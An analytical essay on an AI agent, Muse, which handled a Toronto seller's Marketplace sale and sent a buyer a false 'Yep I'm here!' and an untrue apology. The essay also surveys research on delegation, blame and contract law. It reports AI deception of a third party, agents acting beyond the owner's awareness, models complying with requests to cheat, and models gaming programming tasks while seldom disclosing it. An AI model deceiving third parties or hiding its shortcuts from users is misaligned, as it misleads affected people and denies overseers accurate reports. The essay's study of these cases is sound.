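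People often apologise in borrowed words. They buy cards with printed verses, and children repeat what their parents tell them to say. Such an apology can be sincere, but only if the person apologising knows what he did and regards it as wrong. Goffman wrote in *Relations in Public* (1971) that someone who apologises splits himself in two, a part that did wrong and a part that sides with the person he wronged. If Robb didn't yet know that anything had happened, he couldn't have acknowledged doing wrong or sided with the person he wronged.

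This means an apology requires more of the sender than the other messages do. Robb could commit himself to "still available" by permitting a whole class of replies. He could also have authorised an agent to make promises within limits. But he couldn't have authorised it in September to be sorry on his behalf in November, because he had nothing to be sorry for yet.

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots can offer only rote apologies, which look like sincere ones but can't do some of the important things that apologies do. Muse apologised to Robb on its own account when he told it never to do this again. In CSDN's Chinese version, it replied that he was right, that it was sorry and that this shouldn't have happened. The useful part of an apology like that is whatever changes afterwards. If Muse saved Robb's instruction and obeyed it from then on, that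 helped him much more than the word "sorry" did.

If Muse also wrote the 10:27 apology, the buyer got less than that. The excuse was untrue, and the message blamed Robb before he could consider whether he deserved it. An agent that apologises promptly can also make things harder for its user, because Robb would have had to take back the first apology before he could make a proper one.

Robb eventually gave the buyer a truer account. According to CSDN, which cites *The Guardian*, he told the buyer that Muse had taken over his Marketplace account and arranged the visit without his knowledge. The two made amends. The buyer had messaged from outside the building to ask why Robb would waste his time if he didn't want to sell, resenting an attitude Robb never had. The explanation answered that question, though it isn't clear that it led them to make amends.

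### How recipients react to messages AI wrote

The buyer never agreed to deal with an agent and probably couldn't have spotted one. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents joined online conversations with instructions to behave as human participants and never hint that they were artificial. Some were supportive and others contrarian, so the researchers could test whether people detected the AI in only one of the two styles. A message as short as "Yep I'm here!" gives the buyer very little language to judge, and the paper cites earlier evidence that people decide whether a partner is human from shallow features of the language, which are often poor guides.

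When people learn that AI was involved, they generally think less of the message and its sender. Macquarie University's *People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it* summarizes the research as finding that people regard users of generative AI as less competent and less authentic.

Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman, in *Professionalism and Trustworthiness in AI-Assisted Workplace Writing* (2025), surveyed 1,100 professionals about a congratulatory message from a supervisor. When the supervisor had used only a little AI help, 83% thought the supervisor was sincere, compared with 40% to 52% when the supervisor had used AI heavily. People were more forgiving of their own use of AI than of a supervisor's.

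People can react differently to the same text depending on who they believe wrote it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), by Matan Rubin and colleagues, reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received sympathetic replies. AI wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, though less so if they suspected that the supposed person had used AI. The difference came mostly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care.

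A seller's "Yes, still available" expresses no care, so a buyer may not mind that software wrote it. The 10:27 message is an apology, so its recipient may mind. In *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context* (2023), Ella Glikson and Omri Asscher found that using an AI tool for an apology between colleagues who work in different languages made it seem less authentic and made readers less willing to forgive. Unlike those colleagues, Robb may not have known that he was apologising.

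The main limit of the experiments on AI-assisted writing as evidence about personal agents is that, in nearly all of them, a person decided to send something and AI helped with the words. In Goffman's terms, the experiments change the author but not the person committed by the words. Someone who learns that the sender never saw the message might react more strongly, as the buyer's anger suggests, or might excuse the sender for not knowing about it. Either reaction would be reasonable, and the experiments don't show which is more common.

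### What a third party can do about it

The buyer's only formal way to complain was to rate Robb. He did, but his complaint reached the wrong target. *When Agents Act Unwatched*, by Hanjing Shi and Dominic DiFranzo of Lehigh University, suggests that people in his position seldom have a better way to complain.

The study covered 63 public documents ("artifacts") about agent systems, all released since 2020. Forty-six were research papers, and the other 17 included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. For each document, the researchers recorded whether certain features of the system were clearly visible, partly visible or impossible to determine.

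| Feature | Clearly visible, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| The tools the agent acts through | 40 |
| A record of what the agent did | 37 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 |
| A pause placed before a consequential action | 6 |
| A way to undo or repair the effect | 2 |
| A way to challenge the action and get a review | 1 |

The only clear example of a way to challenge an action came from work on designing AI systems that people can contest, and that work didn't describe an agent. Another 28 documents mentioned a way to challenge an action but gave too little detail to show how it would work. A feedback form counted only if the document described who would review the complaint.

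These figures cover only what the documents describe, and the systems may have features that the documents leave out. There is little reason, for example, for a research paper about an agent that fixes code to describe a complaints procedure. Shi and DiFranzo also chose unusually detailed documents, so the sample doesn't represent agents in general, and one person did the main coding of the documents without an independent check. Still, writers who noticed that their agents affected outsiders nearly always went no further, which is hard to explain by the coding alone.

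They propose giving every consequential action an identifier. The person affected could use it to see only the action that involved them, the authority behind it, the organisation responsible and how to get it corrected, without needing access to the agent or the user's instructions. The buyer might have found a link under "Yep I'm here!" showing that Muse had sent the message under a standing permission, that Meta runs Muse, and where to report a problem.

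A link like that has to leave some things out, because a full explanation of why the message was false would tell the buyer, a stranger standing at Robb's building, that Robb was away from home. Shi and DiFranzo similarly warn that detailed records can be used for surveillance, and would keep them long enough for people to discover what happened, but not forever. Meta could check the complaint against the whole record and give the buyer an answer that doesn't mention where Robb was that evening.

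A review could have removed the bad rating from Robb's account and given the buyer an explanation that didn't depend on Robb's goodwill, though the buyer would still have lost his evening.

### Whether every message should carry a label

A simpler remedy is to tell recipients at the start that they are dealing with an AI agent. Some laws already require this in certain conversations, but the buyer has a good reason to want it even where no law does.

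Suppose, to invent a figure, that one in twenty pickups arranged by an agent falls through. The buyer's trip took about 80 minutes, with an hour of driving and about 20 minutes of waiting, so he would lose an average of 4 minutes per pickup. He could avoid that risk by spending a few seconds asking Robb to confirm the pickup himself, but he has no reason to think of asking unless he knows that he is dealing with an agent.

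A label wouldn't have fixed everything that went wrong. The Macquarie article uses philosopher John Danaher's framework, which distinguishes deceptions about the outside world, deceptions that fake an inner state, and deceptions that hide a real capacity or state. "Yep I'm here!" was about the outside world and would have been just as false with a label. The apology expressed regret that perhaps nobody felt. A label directly removes only the silence about Muse's involvement.

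Fisher's *Fictionalism about Agentic AI* gives another reason for disclosure. Fisher thinks AI agents aren't really accountable for what they do, but that it can be useful to treat them as if they were, much as readers treat a character in a novel as having done things. For this to be fair, developers must make clear to users that the agent is a fictional individual. Robb knew this about the agent, but nobody had told the buyer.

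Senders have reasons to resist disclosing their use of AI. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report thirteen experiments covering supervisors, professors, investment funds and others. People consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who didn't, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use. Senders therefore have an incentive to disclose only if they expect to be caught. Since recipients are poor at spotting AI, most senders who say nothing can expect to go undetected, and leaving disclosure to them will mostly penalise the honest ones.

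On Marketplace, Meta runs both the agent and the service that delivers its messages, so it could label those messages itself instead of leaving disclosure to sellers. Buyers would trust sellers somewhat less, and Meta's product would lose some of its appeal, but no seller would lose out to a less honest one using the same agent.

Labels have other drawbacks. If every message were labelled, people who use AI because they have dyslexia, or because they are writing in their third language, would face undeserved suspicion. A fraudster would learn that he is writing to software, which he could then try to manipulate. If the label says that the owner isn't reading, he may also learn that nobody is home. And people stop noticing a label that appears under every message, just as they tap "approve" without reading by the fiftieth prompt.

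A label can also be too vague to help. "Written with AI" could mean that an AI corrected a comma or that it made a sale without the seller's knowledge. Moses Ma tentatively suggested on a web-standards mailing list that agents have their own pronouns, such as "hx" for a human's proxy and "ax" for an autonomous agent, to signal who is ultimately responsible (quoted in Karp, 2026). The distinction is useful, but someone buying a second-hand keyboard can't be expected to know what the pronouns mean.

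Clearly labeling a message as AI-written doesn't entitle the sender to the recipient's time. In *Don't be a meat proxy for an LLM*, Carrigan shares a complaint about colleagues who answer a question by pasting in a long reply and saying that Claude wrote it. They deceive nobody, but they leave the reader to work through the text and check it, which they could have done first.

Labelling every message therefore seems excessive for some messages and inadequate for others. Recipients mostly need to know whether the person has seen the message, especially when they are about to spend money, travel or forgive someone because of it. A draft that Robb has read and approved needs no label, just as a letter typed by a secretary needs none. A routine answer about the keyboard's condition would benefit from a small mark on the conversation. Before the buyer set out, he should have seen a plain sentence: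 "Matt's AI agent arranged this pickup, and Matt hasn't confirmed it yet."

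## Experiments on how delegation changes conduct and blame

With a label like that, the buyer would also know whom to blame if nobody came down. Robb seems to have used Muse only to save time, but some people delegate because a go-between makes it easier to treat someone badly, or harder for the victim to blame them. Economists and psychologists have tested how delegation affects honesty and generosity, mostly with small sums of money, and have used invented stories to find out whom people blame.

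### Hiring someone to be selfish

Much of this research uses the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the division. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) had people play it repeatedly, either dividing the money themselves or hiring agents to do it. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, often close to nothing. A principal could keep hiring an agent who gave little without personally refusing anyone money, and the agent could feel that he was only doing his job.

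Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether victims are more lenient toward people who delegate. Groups of four students in Zurich shared 20 points, with each point worth about $2.40. Player A could give everyone 5 points or choose an unfair split that gave 9 each to A and player B and 1 each to the two receivers. A could also delegate the choice to B. One receiver could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from the other players.

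When A chose the unfair split himself, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from him. When he left the choice to B and B chose the unfair split, receivers took only 1.31 from A and 3.96 from B. Many people in A's role seem to have expected this, since 56% of them delegated when receivers could punish, compared with 17% when receivers couldn't.

In another version, A could leave the choice to a die that picked the unfair split 40% of the time. When the die picked that split, receivers took 2.98 points from A, compared with 4.64 when he chose it directly. Delegating to a die therefore reduced A's punishment by about 36%, compared with about 69% for delegating to a person.

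Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility that depends on how far each person's act raises the chance of the bad result. Let *p*₀ be the chance that a receiver expects at the start and *p*₁ the higher chance once A has delegated. If B then chooses the unfair split, A's share of the responsibility is

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀),

and B bears the rest. Suppose *p*₀ is 20% and *p*₁ is 40%. A has caused 20 of the 80 percentage points between the starting chance and certainty, so he bears a quarter of the responsibility. If a die takes B's place, A bears all of it, because the measure never holds chance responsible. It predicted punishment better than theories based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions, although receivers were more lenient towards an A who used the die than it implies they should be.

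In the keyboard sale, Robb's share of responsibility depends heavily on whether Muse is more like B or the die. Suppose a buyer puts the chance of a wasted trip at 2% before he knows who is handling the sale, and at 5% once he learns that it's Muse. If Muse can bear responsibility as B does, Robb's share is 0.03/0.98, or about 3%. If it can't, Robb bears all of the responsibility except any share that belongs to Meta.

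Delegating only the announcement of a decision can backfire. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, either the decision maker or a spokesperson told recipients how the decision maker had divided the money. When blame could be shifted, recipients punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson announced an unfair division than if the decision maker did. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the news. A seller who wants to back out of a deal may therefore make things worse for himself by having an agent tell the buyer.

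### How vague instructions invite cheating

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid participants to report ten rolls of a die. The payment rose from one cent for a reported 1 to six cents for a reported 6, so participants could earn more by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or left the reporting to a machine, which they instructed in one of three ways.

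| How participants reported the rolls | Share who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Wrote rules for the machine | About 75% |
| Chose the machine's training data | About 50% |
| Set only a goal for the machine | About 15% |

The people who wrote rules told the machine what to report for each of the six numbers. Those who trained it picked one of three sets of example reports, one honest, one sometimes inflated and one with only sixes. The people who set a goal turned a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

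Köbis and colleagues attribute this to plausible deniability. Most people don't want to see themselves, or be seen, as liars. A rule such as "if the die shows 1, report 6" is hard to see as anything but a lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to say how the machine should make the money. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the training-data results, because a separate group of people mostly predicted correctly what a machine would do with each set of examples.

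But deniability can't easily explain why only 75% of the people who wrote rules were honest. To cheat, they had to spell out the lie in full, and Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected them to cheat more than people who reported for themselves. Perhaps people find it easier to write a lie down once than to tell it ten times, or easier to let a machine tell it than to tell it themselves.

The 15% figure also depends on how the researchers defined honesty. They counted people as honest only if they turned the dial all the way to accuracy, so anyone who stopped one notch short was classed as a partial cheat. The main findings held when they analysed the reported numbers instead, so the order of the groups seems more reliable than the exact percentages.

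In a second study of 801 people, those with a machine available could choose whether to use it. Among those who used it, the percentages were nearly the same as in the first study. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more people would delegate when they could give vague instructions. About half delegated with each kind of machine, so people apparently didn't seek out deniability, though many used it when they had it.

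The participants had little at stake. They all saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so cheating could earn them at most 25 cents. They also knew that false reports were possible and would earn them more money. Robb knew neither of these things when he tapped "always allow", so the experiment gives no reason to think that he wanted Muse to lie for him.

Suppose a selling agent has a setting called "get the best price". A seller who chose it might be happy for the agent to invent a rival buyer, though he would never type "tell them someone else has offered more". Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easier for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions. A designer such as Meta could follow this advice by having the agent show the seller its intended tactics before it starts.

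### Plain-language instructions

People usually give Muse instructions in ordinary sentences, and Köbis and colleagues found much less cheating with written instructions than with the dial. They asked 390 people to write instructions for a human agent and for a machine agent. About 25% of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, according to what the writers said they intended. People didn't reliably request more dishonesty from machines than from humans.

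A tax-reporting task gave a slightly different result. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had an agent report their income, 35% of which would go to the Red Cross as a tax. On average, they wanted a human agent to declare 85.0% of it and a machine agent 82.9%. Independent raters saw no difference in honesty between the instructions for human agents and those for machines. Each participant wrote instructions for both agents, which may have encouraged people to treat them alike.

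The way people give instructions seems to matter more than whether a machine receives them. A person who writes to an agent in sentences has to put the request into words, and "report all sixes" is about as embarrassing to write to a program as to a stranger. But ordinary language can be as vague as a dial setting, and an instruction like "do whatever it takes to sell this" leaves an agent plenty of room to lie.

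People can also delegate dishonesty without giving instructions, by choosing a dishonest agent. In a supplementary study, participants picked an agent after seeing its past reports of die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

### Whether the agent goes along with it

A dishonest request does harm only if the agent carries it out. Köbis and colleagues gave the instructions to other participants and offered them five cents for each roll they reported as the principal wanted. These human agents still complied with only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, depending on the task. Four language models complied with about 95% of such requests in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task.

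The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, released between 2023 and 2024, so the rates describe models that few people now use. The researchers also tried adding warnings. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity had little effect on most of the models in the die-roll task. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's own message. Such a ban is hard to use in practice because a user who wants the agent to lie won't add it, and a company can't write one for every possible lie.

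Tests of newer models have mostly examined whether they cheat without being told to. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models programming tasks that they could not complete honestly. GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas, but cheated in 86% of the programming tasks. Three models cheated a total of 264 times, and clearly explained the problem to the user in only 27% of those cases.

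Nobody had asked these models to cheat, so the results don't show whether they would obey a dishonest seller. But the results may be more worrying for the user, because a user whose agent cheats without saying so really doesn't know about it, while the people who turned Köbis's dial could pretend not to know what the machine would do.

*Trilemma* (2026) tests a conflict closer to the one behind "Yep I'm here!" It places agents in a simulated company, with invented employees, messages and calendars, where honesty, confidentiality and finishing the task conflict. Muse could have avoided both lying and revealing Robb's absence by writing "I'll have to check", but the sale would have remained unsettled.

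### Leaving a social decision to ChatGPT

In Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants in a dictator game divided $10 with a recipient. They could involve ChatGPT in the decision, although this made the experiment take much longer. About 35% involved it, and they gave significantly less than the others. Participants who held the AI more responsible for the outcome were more likely to use it.

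Participants chose whether to use ChatGPT, so those who used it might have been planning to give less anyway. Tontrup and Sprigman have some evidence against this, since the people most likely to use it generally care more about others and would presumably feel worse about keeping the money. They also ran a version with an ordinary computer program instead of ChatGPT, to separate the effect of a seemingly responsible AI from that of any machine. In the main version, ChatGPT's only part in the payment was to tell the recipient about a code he needed to collect it. If that was enough to ease someone's conscience, an agent that writes the whole refusal might ease it further.

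*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 3,552 people, most of whom played five games that test fairness, trust and cooperation. In some groups, one player in each pair could let ChatGPT decide for them, and the outcome affected both players' earnings. These players delegated 38% of decisions when the other player would find out and 41% when the other player wouldn't.

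When people had ChatGPT play games on their behalf, their partners treated it worse than they treated a human player, even though a person still received the payoff. 62% trusted ChatGPT with money, compared with 74% who trusted a human player, and 49% cooperated with it in a prisoner's dilemma, compared with 56% who cooperated with a human player. Giving ChatGPT the user's answers to seven personality questions beforehand made no difference to earnings.

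When partners couldn't tell whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved about as well as they did towards people. They suspected that others were delegating, but this didn't change how they behaved. So a seller who discloses that an AI agent is acting for him may lose some of a buyer's cooperation as well as some trust.

Onlookers also judge agents by a stricter standard in some roles. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked people in the UK and the US to rate how appropriate different ways of sharing money were, and paid them for matching the most common answer. People rated offers as less appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf, though the most common answers didn't change. They also thought it more acceptable to reject an offer from a machine, but they didn't mind a machine rejecting an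 offer. If this carries over to Marketplace, an agent will cause less offence by turning down a lowball offer than by making one.

### Blame for the owner and praise for the robot

Washington and Friedman (2025), in *The Double Standard of Ownership*, ran three experiments with 746 people in the United States. In the second, participants read a story in which Ari attacks a man who has entered Jim's backyard. Depending on the version, Ari was Jim's pet, robot, child or employee (a security guard). Some participants read that the man was a criminal and rated how much praise Jim and Ari each deserved. Others read that he was an elderly neighbor with dementia and rated how much blame each deserved.

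On a 7-point scale, the robot's owner got 0.98 points more blame than the robot for the attack on the neighbor, but 0.69 points less praise for the attack on the criminal. Pet owners also got more blame but less praise than their pets. The security guard got both more blame and more praise than his employer.

Washington and Friedman suggest that harm makes people look for someone who should have prevented it, while a good result doesn't prompt a similar search. People may also have praised the robot because they were surprised to see one do something heroic. The third experiment tested this by adding stories in which the owner acted himself, but it used only dogs. In that experiment, owners and dogs got similar blame, and owners still got much less praise for what their dogs did.

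If people think of Muse as Robb's robot, they would praise Muse for a good sale and blame Robb for a bad one. But Robb doesn't own Muse the way Jim owns his robot, and nobody in these stories had designed the robot or chosen its settings. The ratings could change a good deal if the stories included a maker.

### How blame changes with who decided

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much a user and an AI system each decided. Participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts and rated how much blame the user and the AI system each deserved, on a scale from 0 to 100.

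| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the aim and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

The user's blame falls sharply from the first row to the second, but the AI also decides more and the user no longer asks for a crime, so either change could explain the drop. In the third row the AI decides still more, yet the user's blame barely changes. This suggests that participants cared more about whether the user had asked for something wrong than about how much he had left to the AI. Robb asked for nothing wrong, so they would probably have judged him fairly leniently.

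Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles and found that people blamed a human more than an AI for playing the same part. When an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack accounts, participants rated the person's blame at about 94 and the AI's at about 25. Before the swap, they had rated the AI that made the same choice at 74 and the user who gave the same innocent instruction at 50.

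In another version, the story included the AI's developer, a company that had either skipped its safety tests or ignored the results. Participants saw the company as a major cause of the harm. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed, but they judged the user less harshly, especially if he had asked only for money. Robb may likewise have received some of the blame because the buyer hadn't heard of Meta's part in the sale.

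Hacking a bank is very different from mishandling a pickup, and these participants knew who had decided what. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) left unclear who had decided what in four studies about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake with loans, such as discriminating against some applicants. Participants gave a human team member 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an AI than when it was another person. This happened even when they had to imagine being that team member.

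Nyilasy and colleagues think people see AI as less free to choose, so people expect the human to have stepped in. The researchers hadn't published their analysis plan in advance, but the effect appeared in all four studies. Together with Carro and Lagnado's results, the studies suggest that people blame an AI when a story makes clear that it chose the harmful act, and tend to blame the human when they can't tell. Outsiders reading Robb's messages usually couldn't tell whether the AI had made the choice.

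Lighter AI involvement can reduce the blame a person receives. In *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone* (2020), Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung had people hold conversations through a messaging app, with or without AI-suggested replies. When a conversation went badly, participants assigned some of the responsibility to the AI and held their human partner less responsible. This reverses the usual crumple zone, in which a person absorbs blame for a machine. But these participants knew that AI was suggesting replies, whereas the Toronto buyer didn't know an AI was involved and so couldn't blame it.

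### Credit for words that AI wrote

In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2024), Fiona Draxler and colleagues found that people didn't consider themselves the owners or authors of personal texts that AI had generated for them, but tended not to publicly name the AI as the author. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text.

Brian Earp and colleagues studied how people judge users of AI-generated text in *Credit and Blame for AI-Generated Content* (2024), an experiment with about 1,800 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants generally gave a user more credit for useful text if the model had learned from the user's own earlier writing than if it was a standard model. For harmful text, the kind of model mostly didn't affect how much they blamed the user. Someone who trains an agent on his own emails might therefore get more credit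 for its good messages, but probably not less blame for its bad ones.

Hong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Owning what one did not make*, propose the related hypothesis that delegating to an AI instead of a person reduces the credit a user gets more than it reduces the blame. Their article is conceptual and doesn't test the hypothesis, but it gives a sensible reason why credit might fall more than blame. Credit often depends on having made something, while blame can depend on having been able to check it or hold it back. For example, a manager who approves an email her secretary wrote may be blamed for it because she could have stopped it.

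### Where the blame goes when AI can't bear it

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines what people who blame an AI system do once they learn that it can't pay, apologise or stand trial. In the study, 199 people acted as jurors and divided the fault for accidental harms among the victim, the user, the company that ran the AI, and the AI itself. In one case, an AI agent deleted a business's data.

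About 36% of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one of the two cases they judged. One juror put most of the blame on the AI because it had "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". The amount of fault jurors gave the AI had little to do with how human they considered AI systems in general.

The researchers then told the jurors that an AI isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and had them divide the fault again. Three jurors who had first given the same division now gave quite different ones.

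| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror moved the AI's entire share of the fault to the company. The second divided it among the remaining parties in proportion to the fault each already had. The third increased the victim's and the user's combined share by more than the AI's entire share, and reduced the company's.

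In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, jurors moved at least some fault to the victim, the user or both. In 26 of the 95 judgments where the comparison was possible, the victim or the user got more than a proportional share. All the jurors heard that the AI couldn't bear fault, so some might have changed their answers simply because they were thinking about the case a second time.

Even so, the result should worry people in Robb's position, and people in the buyer's position even more. Someone could easily say at first that Muse caused the wasted trip and then, on learning that Muse can't be at fault, decide that the buyer should have phoned before driving half an hour, even though the buyer had done nothing new to deserve blame.

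### Why assigned blame may not be deserved

Experiments like these measure the blame people assign, and people can be wrong about it. Some differences in blame are easy to defend. For example, it seems fair to blame player A less when player B was free to choose the equal split and didn't. Other differences depend on things that have little to do with what anyone deserves.

The way a story describes the AI can affect how much people blame its user. Carro and Lagnado told some participants that the AI consisted of a language model, which planned the hacking, and a separate tool, which carried it out. The blame the user received fell from about 50 to 28, although he gave the same innocent instruction as before. It's hard to see how he could deserve less blame for the same instruction. A company could apparently reduce the blame its customers receive by describing the parts of its AI in more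 detail.

Blame also depends on luck. When A delegated, receivers in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment took 1.31 points from A if B chose the unfair split, but only 0.24 if B chose the fair one. A had done the same thing in both cases and couldn't have known what B would do. Losing four points gives a receiver an understandable reason to be angrier, but it isn't evidence that A behaved worse.

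The blame people assign still affects whom they trust, whom they rate badly and which companies lose customers. But a seller's rating can't show whether he was right to let an agent handle his sales. If Robb had happened to stay in that evening, the buyer would probably have collected the keyboard and left satisfied, even though Robb's decision to tap "always allow" would have been the same.

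## Who is liable in law

A lawyer would ask whether Muse had bound Robb to sell the keyboard at the price it accepted and, separately, who should pay for the wasted trip. The answers can differ because people often owe compensation to someone they have no contract with. Companies have so far fought mostly over a third question, whether an agent may use a person's account when the business running the service objects.

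### Whether a deal made by software binds its user

Lawmakers wrote rules for contracts made by software long before language models could handle sales. The main American rules are in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model statute that every state except New York has adopted. Section 14 allows a program to form a contract with a person or another program, even if nobody reviewed what the program did. Section 9 determines whose contract it is by attributing an electronic message to a person if the message was that person's act. The official comment counts what someone's program does as their own act because the program is their tool.

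The comment says that programs might one day act autonomously and leaves courts to adapt the rules if they do, so it isn't certain how a court would apply section 9 to Muse.

Section 10 covers only some errors. Suppose a buyer means to offer Muse $10 but types $100. He can escape the deal if Muse gave him no chance to prevent or correct the error, as long as he promptly reports it and doesn't keep any benefit. A seller whose own agent makes an error doesn't have this right and must rely on the ordinary law of mistake. Virginia Code provisions on software licences and similar deals go a little further, letting a court grant relief when two electronic agents reach an agreement through fraud or "electronic mistake".

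The ordinary law of mistake doesn't help much. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange cancelled the trades, and Singapore's highest court held that it had no right to do so. The mistake would have mattered if the seller had known about it, but a program knows nothing, so most of the judges asked what its programmer had known. Robb would similarly have to show that the buyer knew something had gone wrong, which is hard because a low price for a used keyboard usually looks like a bargain.

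The United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL) adopted a newer set of rules, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in July 2024 (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law has no legal force until a legislature enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. That person cannot avoid attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.

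Article 8, which countries may leave out, makes an exception. The other party can't rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Suppose Muse had sold the keyboard for one cent. Robb could hardly have expected that, and a buyer who knew he was dealing with software should have known it. The actual buyer thought he was writing to Robb, so he had no reason to suspect that Robb didn't expect the price, and he could rely on it.

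A seller would have a legal reason to disclose that an AI agent is acting for him, because a buyer who knew this would find it harder to hold him to a price he never expected.

The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and scholars, published model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. These rules also start by attributing the assistant's acts to the consumer, but they protect the consumer more. People who buy through an assistant would keep their usual rights, which in the EU generally include 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase, so someone whose assistant ordered the wrong kettle could usually return it. The assistant's supplier would also have to let consumers set limits on it and stop it before it concluded a contract. The rules cover only consumers dealing with businesses, so they wouldn't help a private seller like Robb. *ELI Model Contractual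 Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) sets out separate terms for deals between businesses, but the Institute had not approved them as of the May draft.

### The keyboard sale in Ontario

Robb lives in Toronto, so the most relevant statute is Ontario's *Electronic Commerce Act, 2000*. It defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds "without review by an individual at the time", and Muse fits that definition. Under section 20, an electronic agent and an individual can form a contract, so Robb could not argue that the deal was void just because software had made it.

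It is less certain that the contract would bind Robb. The Act has no rule attributing an electronic agent's acts to its user, so a court would turn to general contract law. It would ask what a reasonable person in the buyer's position would have understood, and give little weight to what Robb privately intended. The buyer saw an acceptance from Robb's account about Robb's keyboard. Robb could argue that nobody is bound by what a hacker types into their account, but the comparison is rather weak because he gave Muse access and told it to answer buyers. A lawyer might expect Robb to lose this point, though no Canadian court seems to have decided it for a personal agent.

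A court might also doubt that the two had made a binding contract. People on Marketplace often agree to a pickup and then drop out, and many would be surprised to hear they had broken a contract. The messages named a price, an item and a time, which is usually enough for a contract, but a judge could find that neither side would reasonably expect to be bound until they met and the buyer paid.

The Act's rule on errors doesn't help Robb. Section 21 covers an individual who makes a material error when dealing with another person's electronic agent, so it could have released the buyer from a mistyped offer but couldn't release Robb from Muse's bad bargain. Section 22 doesn't help him either. Under that section, the law presumes that someone has received a message once it reaches a system they use for messages of that kind and they can retrieve it. The buyer's messages from outside the building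 therefore probably counted as received by Robb, even though he was out and hadn't seen them.

Suppose a court did find a contract, in which Muse had agreed to $10 for a keyboard that would cost the buyer $15 elsewhere. The buyer's usual damages would be the $5 difference. He might claim his petrol instead, but he couldn't expect much for the lost evening. He also couldn't insist on delivery, since the messages specified pickup only. Filing the claim would cost him more than he could win, which is probably why disputes like this one end in a bad rating.

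### When a company's chatbot gives the wrong answer

The buyer could also claim compensation without relying on a contract. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the best-known Canadian case about a chatbot, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could book a flight at once and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, explained on another page of the website, didn't allow applications after travel.

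Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, so the airline had to pay him about $650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

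Air Canada had chosen the chatbot, could check its answers against its own policy, and dealt with Moffatt in its own name. No single party was in that position in the keyboard sale. Muse wrote to the buyer in Robb's name, but he had no practical way to test what it would write. Meta could test Muse but had told the buyer nothing in its own name.

This makes a claim against Meta difficult. Canadian courts allow negligence claims for purely financial losses in only a few situations. In the one that helped Moffatt, roughly, the defendant must have taken on responsibility for a statement and the claimant must have relied on it. The buyer relied on Robb and had never heard of Muse. He could sue Robb, but he would have to show that Robb was careless in tapping "always allow", and he might well fail.

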